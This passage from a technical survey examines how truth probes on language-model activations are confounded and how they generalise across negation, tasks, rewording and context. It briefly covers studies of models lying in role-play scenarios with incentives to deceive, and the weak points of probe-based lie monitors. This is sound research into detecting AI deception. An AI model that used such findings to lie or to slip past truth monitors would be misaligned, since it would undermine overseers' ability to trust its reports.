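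Counterfactual edits can also serve as training data. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik et al., 2019) tested this partly on a task in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the hypotheses reached 69% accuracy, so it could predict many labels from their wording. Kaushik and colleagues then had premises and hypotheses rewritten to change the label. Because the same hypothesis now appeared with different labels, a model retrained on only the hypotheses from the original and rewritten examples reached just 44%.

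Mixing revised examples into the training data raised scores on revised test examples but slightly lowered them on original ones. Among models given both sentences and trained on 8,300 examples, one trained only on original examples scored 77.8% on original test examples and 55.4% on revised ones, while one trained on a mix scored 73.5% and 67.1%. A model trained only on examples with revised premises scored 66.3% on new examples of that kind and 50.6% on original ones, so edited text may have regularities of its own. To test this possibility, Kaushik and colleagues trained models to tell original text from revised text.

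The same problem arises when researchers edit true statements into false ones. Changing "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" makes the statement false, but also makes it less likely to appear in text and separates two names that often occur together. If every false statement is an edited one, a probe can learn to detect edits. Creating half of the pairs by editing commonly repeated false statements into true ones would reduce this problem.

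Inserting "not" also changes a statement's truth value, but it adds a word. Negating true and false statements equally often corrects for this. In the city data of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 1,376 of the 2,768 true statements and 1,374 of the 2,732 false ones are negated, so detecting negation alone would give an AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

### A dataset that crosses knowledge with abstention

A crossed design includes every combination of the properties it is meant to separate. Von Klinski and colleagues partly did this by placing both true and false answers after a character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label. A full crossed design can separate truth from two confounds discussed earlier, abstention and the model's familiarity with a question. In ordinary data, a model tends to answer the questions it knows and abstain on some of the others, so two of the four combinations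 of familiarity and abstention are rare. Researchers can fill these gaps by supplying the replies themselves.

1. Collect questions with the same form and the same type of answer, such as "Which country is the city of Riga in?" Use real places, including obscure ones, because invented names look unusual.
2. Ask the model each question ten times in different wordings. Count the question as known if at least nine replies are right, and as unknown if at most one is right and the replies vary. Drop the rest.
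3. Write three replies to each question, all of similar length: the correct country, a wrong country and "I don't know". Use each country equally often as a correct and as a wrong reply.
4. Feed every reply to the model after its question and record the frozen probe's score at the final full stop.

The table shows the score that a probe would give each reply if it detected one property only.

| Question | Reply | Truth | Model's belief | Abstention | Familiarity |
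|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Correct country | High | High | Low | High |
| Known | Wrong country | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Known | "I don't know" | Low | Low | High | High |
| Unknown | Correct country | High | Middle | Low | Low |
| Unknown | Wrong country | Low | Middle | Low | Low |
| Unknown | "I don't know" | High | High | High | Low |

In the truth column, "I don't know" is false when the model knows the answer. A probe trained on labels that follow TruthfulQA's rule might give "I don't know" a high score whether or not the model knows the answer.

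Most model-generated data contain many correct answers to known questions and many wrong answers to unknown ones. A probe for truth, belief or familiarity would score the correct answers higher, so a high AUROC on such data supports all three interpretations equally. On the crossed dataset, however, a probe for familiarity or abstention would perform at chance when separating correct from wrong answers to known questions. A familiarity probe would also score "I don't know" higher after a known question than after an unknown one, while a truth or belief probe would do the opposite.

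Correct and wrong answers to unknown questions differ in truth but not in the model's belief. However, if the model has no information about a city, its activations cannot reveal which country is correct, so every probe should have an AUROC near 0.5. This comparison is therefore useful as a check on the dataset. An AUROC of 0.7 would mean that the model had more information than its replies suggested, or that the text contained a clue to the answer, such as a Portuguese-sounding name for a city in Brazil. Separating truth from belief requires another group of questions, which the model answers confidently and consistently but wrongly.

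A probe for familiarity may respond to differences in city names instead, because the cities a model knows are more famous than those it doesn't. Comparing two models on questions that only one of them can answer would help. If each model's probe gives higher scores to the questions that model can answer, the names alone cannot explain the result. Ashuach and colleagues found that two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so at most about a fifth of the questions would be usable.

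### How many conflict cases a test needs

Conflict cases are the most informative examples, but they are often rare. If a probe is at chance, its AUROC on a test set with $n_1$ true and $n_2$ false examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}.$$

In about 95% of samples, the measured AUROC of such a probe falls within two standard errors of 0.5.

| True examples | False examples | Standard error | Range expected at chance |
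|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.42–0.58 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.32–0.68 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.21–0.79 |

With 4 true and 200 false examples, AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.25 are both compatible with chance, so the test cannot show whether the probe works or ranks conflict cases backwards. More false examples would hardly help, because with only four true ones the standard error cannot fall below 0.144.

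A standard error of 0.05 requires about 67 conflict cases in each class, or 134 in total. If truth and the confound correlate at 0.9, one example in 20 is a conflict case, so an unselected dataset needs about 2,700 examples to contain enough. At a correlation of 0.99, it needs about 27,000. Writing the 134 conflict cases by hand is usually easier.

The formula also assumes independent examples. Ten paraphrases of each of ten answers count as 100 examples but contain much less information than 100 separate answers. A researcher can allow for this by sampling whole questions instead of single answers when estimating the uncertainty.

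Large effects can be detected with fewer cases. Jayabahu tested each probe on about 150 rival trials, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.05 if the two values of the bit were equally common. The AUROCs of 0.006 and 1.000 are therefore about ten standard errors from chance. The stratified AUROC of 0.60 in the length example is much less certain. Each length has 80 answers of one class and 20 of the other, and the average over the two lengths has a standard error of 0.05, so 0.60 is only about two standard errors above chance, a borderline result.

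### Changing the activations

Unlike the controls so far, an intervention tests whether the model uses what a probe reads, by changing the activations and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two labelled statements about Spanish words and a new one to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". At the end of the new statement, they added a probe's direction to the activations if the statement was false and subtracted the direction if it was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it changed the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

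Let $PD$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". It averages $PD^+$ on true statements, $PD^-$ on false ones and $PD^-_*$ on false ones after the change. The normalised indirect effect is

$$\frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}.$$

Suppose $PD$ averages 0.80 for true statements and −0.60 for false ones, and the change raises the average for false statements to 0.59. The effect is this rise divided by the original gap between the averages, or 1.19/1.40 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete switch. The table gives results for LLaMA-2-13B.

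| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 |

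The two methods classified the translations about equally well, but the mass-mean directions had much larger effects. An accurate probe can therefore find a direction that the model hardly uses. Similarly, in Jayabahu's game, adding the direction of a perfectly accurate probe made almost none of the model's answers to rivals truthful.

A large effect shows that the model uses something along the direction, but doesn't show that it is truth. The direction from likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, which Marks and Tegmark suggest may be because truth and likelihood correlate so strongly on the translations. In LLaMA-2-70B, the directions differ more clearly when used to make the model treat true statements as false. The likelihood direction had an effect of 0.27, compared with 0.95 for the mass-mean direction from cities and their negations.

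The two-feature calculation shows how a confounded direction can have a causal effect. With a correlation of 0.5, the mass-mean direction was $u + 0.5v$, where $u$ has length 1 and $v$ has length 2. Adding it moves the activation by 1 along both truth and the confound. If the model's output depended only on the confound, the intervention would still change the output.

An intervention is more informative when truth and the confound predict different outputs. In negated translations, likely statements tend to be false, so a likelihood direction and a truth direction might have different effects. Randomising the answer words, as Jayabahu did with letters, would also rule out a direction that merely makes the word "TRUE" more probable.

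### Published criteria for a valid probe

Philosophers have asked what else a researcher must show before claiming that a model represents a property. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
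- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain mistakes. For example, a model might judge "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. It also objects that Harding makes claims about representation less general by tying representation to a particular task.

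Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, deal with belief specifically. Their four criteria come in degrees.

| Criterion | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs |
| Coherence | Readings are consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations of statements |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects |
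| Use | The model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on beliefs, to decide what to output |

They treat Harding's misrepresentation criterion as redundant here, because testing for use already involves swapping true and false representations. They cite Marks and Tegmark's intervention as evidence for use, but add that a full test is hard because a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs yet produce opposite outputs.

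Neither set of criteria removes the need for conflict cases. An answer's length could meet all three of Harding's criteria: a model's activations could carry information about it, the model could use that information to decide when to stop writing, and the information could sometimes be wrong. If length and truth always agreed in the data, a researcher could not tell whether the evidence was about length or truth.

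Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge a similar problem with accuracy. Researchers can only test it on settled and unambiguous facts, where truth coincides with properties like "true and easily verifiable online" or "accepted by the scientific community". Questions about popular misconceptions can separate truth from what most people believe, but no test set can separate it from what experts accept, because its makers rely on experts for the labels.

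## Negation, new tasks and rewording as tests under distribution shift

Counterfactual datasets take time to write, so many researchers instead test a frozen probe on existing data that differ from its training data in topic, form or source. This distribution shift can expose a confound only if it changes the relation between the confound and truth. Suppose ChatGPT wrote the false answers in two datasets, one about films and one about chemistry, and made them longer than the true answers in both. A probe that detects only length would transfer from films to chemistry with no loss of accuracy.

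### What a shift can reveal

The two-feature calculation shows how much the result depends on the new data. The confounded probe there gave each example a score of $t + 2c$, where $t$ is truth and $c$ the confound. Let $q$ be the share of new examples in which the two match. A true example then scores 3 with probability $q$ and outranks every false one. Otherwise it scores −1 and outranks only the false examples that score −3, which are a share $q$ of them. The AUROC is therefore

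$$q + (1-q)\,q = q(2-q).$$

| Relation of confound to truth in the new data | Share that match | Confounded probe | Detector of the confound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 75% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| None | 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Partly reversed | 25% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Fully reversed | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the relation between the confound and truth stays the same, the probe's AUROC is again 0.94, however unfamiliar the topic. If the confound is unrelated to truth, the AUROC is still 0.75, which looks like partial success even though the probe ranks every conflict case backwards. The AUROC falls below 0.5 only once the relation has clearly reversed.

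A probe may score low on new data for reasons other than a confound. The model may not know the new facts, or it may represent truth along a different direction in the new kind of text. If the score is accuracy, the best cutoff between true and false statements may have shifted. Refitting the probe on the new data helps to distinguish these cases, although the refitted probe may rely on a confound specific to that data.

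A high score can come from a confound that both datasets share. For instance, Lu's self-judgement direction transferred between mathematics and film questions better than the correctness direction did.

| Relation of confound to truth in the new data | AUROC of the frozen probe | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | High | Nothing about this confound, which could explain both scores |
| Unchanged | Low | The probe uses something else, or the model represents the confound differently here |
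| Absent | Close to 1 | The probe detects more than this confound |
| Absent | Close to 0.5 | The probe relied on the confound, or the model lacks the facts or represents truth differently |
| Reversed | Close to 1 | The confound does not dominate the score |
| Reversed | Close to 0 | The probe follows the confound or something that reverses with it |

### Negation

Negation can reverse a confound without changing the topic. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which had been trained only on affirmative statements, on statements with "not" inserted. It failed, and they concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not outside it.

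Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trace this failure to two directions in the activations. They used statements on six topics and their negations. For example, "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false, and it becomes true with "does not mean". Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate each activation by

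$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation in that set of statements. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

On affirmative statements alone, $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are identical, which is another case of perfect aliasing. A mass-mean probe fitted there finds the sum $t_G + t_P$. For negated statements, the gap between the average scores of true and false ones is then proportional to

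$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

The probe therefore tends to rank negated statements correctly if $t_G$ is the longer of the two, and backwards if $t_P$ is longer.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth, using layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. The general direction had AUROCs close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-dependent direction had AUROCs close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

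The polarity-dependent direction does more than detect the word "not", because it also separates true from false affirmative statements, which don't contain the word. The product $\tau p$ is positive for both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France". So the direction may reflect whether the claim was true before it was negated, or only whether the two names often occur together. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that LLaMA-2-70B still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

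Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a truth probe generalises to negated statements depends on the layer. They fitted a separate logistic regression at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they generalised well only in the middle layers.

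The lengths of the two directions show the same pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two equally important directions at layer 12 reflect a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Testing on more affirmative statements could not have distinguished the early probes from the later ones.

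Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute more of a probe's success or failure on negated statements to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic at a time and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. They infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

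Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and tested each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. The failures in weaker models might therefore have disappeared at a later layer.

Refitting confirms that the information is still present under negation in at least some models. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested new probes on negated statements with Llama 3.1 8B, and the AUROC did not fall. In that model, the failure on negation comes from the frozen probe, because nothing in its training favored $t_G$ over $t_G + t_P$.

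Including negated statements in the training data penalizes a probe for relying on features that track truth only in affirmative statements. Bürger and colleagues trained several probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on a topic left out of training. Ordinary logistic regression reached 94.6% accuracy, slightly more than the 93.9% of their own method, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). The high accuracy therefore came mostly from the balanced training data.

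TTPD also allows the cutoff to differ between affirmative and negated statements. Suppose that true and false affirmative statements score 2 and 0, while true and false negated ones score 5 and 3. The AUROC is 1 for each kind, but no single cutoff classifies all four groups correctly, and the AUROC for the combined set is only 0.75. A shift in scores can therefore lower even the AUROC when a researcher combines different kinds of data.

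### Transfer from one task to another

Bürger and colleagues also found features that track truth only within one topic. After they removed both directions from the activations of city statements, a new probe could still separate the true statements from the false ones, but it failed on other topics. If such features are common, training on many kinds of data should help, because a feature that predicts truth in one dataset will be useless in most others.

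Liu and colleagues tested this on a large scale after their TruthfulQA probe transferred poorly. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task, such as reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds: short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion. The table gives average accuracies for LLaMA2-7b-chat.

| Method | No training data from the test tasks | Training data from every test dataset |
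|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if the answer is right | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% | 67.5% |
| Logistic regression | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5% | 71.6% |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. With Mistral-7b, the mass-mean probe reached 77.1% accuracy on the unseen tasks. Liu and colleagues take these results as support for a universal direction, which they describe only as a hypothesis.

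Part of what a probe learns is still specific to the dataset. Logistic regression gained ten percentage points when its training data included the test datasets. On XSum, a set of news summaries, its score rose from 64.0% to 90.2%.

GPT-4's writing style could explain some of the transfer but cannot explain most of it. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for four of the eight test datasets and for some of the training data, so a probe might recognise its style. But the mass-mean probe averaged 71.5% on the other four test datasets, which came with their own wrong options, and 69.4% on the four with GPT-4's false answers.

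Plausibility is harder to rule out. Three of those other four datasets are about how a story or situation continues, and their wrong endings are implausible rather than false. On one of them, COPA, classifying endings by the probability the model assigned to them was 72.5% accurate, slightly better than the mass-mean probe's 71.0%, so success on such data is weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

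Bao and colleagues trained probes on much simpler data, plain affirmative and negated statements, and tested them on examination questions, trivia, questions about a passage and summaries. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes generally did better than chance. On MMLU, they usually had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself. This is good evidence that simple statements and examination questions share a signal, although cleaner labels on the simple statements may also have helped.

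The summaries are a poorer test because the true and false ones differ in source as well as truth. Bao and colleagues took the true ones from XSum and the false ones from a separate collection of annotated errors.

Arithmetic equations are very different from statements about cities. Poulis and colleagues compared several tasks and trained probes at layer 25 on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52". The wrong results were off by at most 10.

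| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with one operation | City statements, their negations, and pairs joined by "and" | 0.96 on average |
| Equations with two operations | Equations with three operations | Below 0.65 |
| Statements that count cities in a list of two | The same with a list of five | 0.57 |
| Statements that count cities in a list of five | The same | 0.82 |

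The result in the first row rules out many confounds, because equations and city statements share almost no wording. It may also rule out a probe that follows only likelihood. The AUROC of 0.96 is an average over three datasets, so the AUROC on negated city statements alone must be at least about 0.87. If likely statements of this kind tend to be false for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as they do for LLaMA-2-70B, a probe that followed only likelihood would usually have ranked false statements above true ones.

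The same experiments show that transfer can be narrow. The probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe refitted on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations contained a usable signal, so missing knowledge does not explain the gap. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can handle a list of two by checking two facts, without counting. They attribute the failure on longer lists to the need for intermediate results, but acknowledge that the statements also get longer as they get harder.

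The poor results on arithmetic may be due to the model itself. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained and tested on equations with three operations had an AUROC of only 0.59.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue against a general truth direction in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained linear classifiers to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, and found that classifiers fitted on different tasks had little in common and did not transfer. Training on several tasks together did not solve the problem, contrary to what Liu and colleagues found. The labels may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues mostly used supplied answers, while a probe for a model's own answers can also pick up the difficulty of the question.

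Probes trained on two tasks can be at right angles, and transfer imperfectly, even when truth has the same direction in both tasks. Suppose that truth moves activations along (1, 0) in both tasks, while an unrelated feature moves them along (1, 1) in task A and a different unrelated feature moves them along (1, −1) in task B. A classifier that cancels the unrelated feature needs the weights (1, −1) in task A and (1, 1) in task B, which are at right angles. Each classifier is perfect on its own task. If the unrelated feature in task B takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, the classifier from task A gives scores of $t + 2c$ there, where $t$ is truth and $c$ is the unrelated feature, for an AUROC of 0.75.

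In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models encode truth along a spectrum of directions from general to specific, and that the type of truth, such as empirical, logical or fictional, limits how far a probe generalises. A general direction would explain the transfer from equations to cities, and more specific ones would explain the features that Bürger and colleagues found for single topics. But the hypothesis could fit almost any mixture of successes and failures unless it predicts in advance which tasks share a direction.

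### Rewording

A change of task changes the facts and the work a model has to do as well as the text. Haller and colleagues kept the facts the same and altered the wording. They added typing errors or stray punctuation, rearranged clauses into an unusual order, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They then measured how unfamiliar the altered text was by its perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right),$$

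where $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $u_i$ after the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, statements with lower perplexity also contained sequences that occur more often in that text.

Across ten models and four datasets, AUROC usually fell as perplexity rose. For Llama 3.1 8B, linear and nonlinear probes started at 0.96 or more on simple statements. The next table shows how steeply AUROC fell for the nonlinear probe on three of the models.

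| Model | Simple statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |

The size of the decline is difficult to interpret. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but with a single predictor a standardised slope must lie between −1 and 1. The slopes may instead be in percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity, in which case −0.43 would mean a loss of 4.3 points for every ten units. The signs are easier to trust, and they show a decline for both Llama models but no clear decline for Gemma.

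Perplexity also does not explain every drop in AUROC, since Haller and colleagues found that translation lowered the AUROC sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity. They used an automatic translator, so translation errors may have contributed to this result. Bürger and colleagues found that a frozen probe lost only a few percentage points of accuracy on German translations that a native speaker had checked.

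Some of the differences between subjects may likewise come from text length. On MMLU, the slopes were around −2 for European and world history and −0.57 for sociology. The history items are roughly ten times as long as the sociology items, and inserting stray punctuation at fixed intervals adds more symbols to a longer text.

Whether this shows a poor probe or fragile knowledge depends on what the researchers kept fixed. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on each altered dataset, so an outdated direction cannot explain the decline. They conclude that the model's knowledge is brittle. The model's own judgements also support this. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B whether simple statements were correct, the slope was −0.64, steeper than for the probes.

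Heavy noise could stop a model from recognising a statement even if the model still knows the fact. Haller and colleagues found a similar decline on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly, but the model had answered them in their original wording. Correct answers to the altered questions would have been better evidence that the model still had the knowledge when the probe became less accurate.

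Haller and colleagues picked the best layer on the original text and kept it for the altered versions. If unusual wording delays the model's processing, the truth signal might appear in a later layer instead. The study therefore shows that truth becomes harder to read from a fixed layer, which matters to anyone who relies on a single-layer probe.

### From constructed statements to realistic text

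Template statements are cleaner than most text that a model produces. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio and colleagues (2025) built harder datasets by sampling more plausible false statements from tables and by turning question-answering collections into true and false statements that depend on the probed model. In the two open models they studied, earlier findings held only in part, and generalisation to the model-generated sets remained difficult.

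Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B generate 20 answers to each of a set of trivia questions, then used a probe trained on plain statements to keep only the answers it classified as true. The probe kept 80.3% of the answers, which raised the share that were correct from 55.3% to 64.1%. These figures imply that it kept about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. The probe carries some information about model-generated answers, but more than a third of those it kept were wrong.

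Bürger and colleagues report a much better result for role-play. They used 26 scenarios, each in one version with an incentive to lie and one without. In one, the prompt says either that a house has hidden termites or that it is free of insects, and an estate agent tells a buyer that there are no known insect problems. The researchers sorted 208 replies by hand and tested their probes on the 49 that were clearly lies and the 55 that were clearly truthful.

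| Method, trained on plain statements | Unseen topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Mass-mean probe | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

Logistic regression was the most accurate method on unseen topics but lost about 15 points on role-play. Its accuracy there also varied by 8 points between training samples. A test on new topics would not have revealed this weakness.

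The success of TTPD and the mass-mean probe is encouraging but does not show what the probes detect. The prompt states whether the house has termites, so a probe could succeed by detecting a contradiction between the reply and the prompt. The incentive to lie may also predict the label, since it differs between the two versions of a scenario. Putting true and false replies after the same prompt, as in the shared-persona test, would make these scenarios more informative.

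### Sensitivity to context

A probe's score for a sentence can also change when only the text before it changes, which is correct if that text affects whether the sentence is true. For example, "The meeting is on Tuesday" may be true after a message that moves the meeting to Tuesday and false after one that cancels it. A valid probe for truth in context should change its score in response to these messages, but not to an unrelated remark about the weather.

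Schouten and colleagues placed supporting or contradicting sentences before the statement they probed. The probes' scores generally changed with this context, but they often also changed with sentences that should have made no difference. The errors varied with the layer, the model and the data. Describing such a score as the model's belief about the statement is therefore incomplete without a description of the context.

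Even asking a model to judge a statement can affect a truthfulness probe. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple statements about cities, the probes fitted under the two conditions were almost at right angles in some layers. Probes fitted on the plain statements also lost much of their performance at certain layers when applied without refitting to the question format.

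When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for plain statements, so the question alone did not cause the change. With "Answer:" at the end, the probe reads the activation from which the model produces its reply, so it may partly detect the coming "yes" or "no". A prefix of random words, with "Answer:" kept at the end, also changed the direction, though less than a request for judgement did. Unlike such requests, it did not improve transfer between tasks, so the extra words cannot explain the whole effect.

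Wrong examples in the context reduced probe performance less. Bao and colleagues put five solved examples before each MMLU question, either all correct or with three wrong ones at the end. Their probes performed almost equally well in both conditions, which suggests that the probes scored the final answer and not the general reliability of the text. But AUROC depends only on how the answers' scores compare with one another, so it would not change if the context raised or lowered all the scores together. Such a shift could cause a monitor with a fixed cutoff to miss more false answers or flag more true ones.
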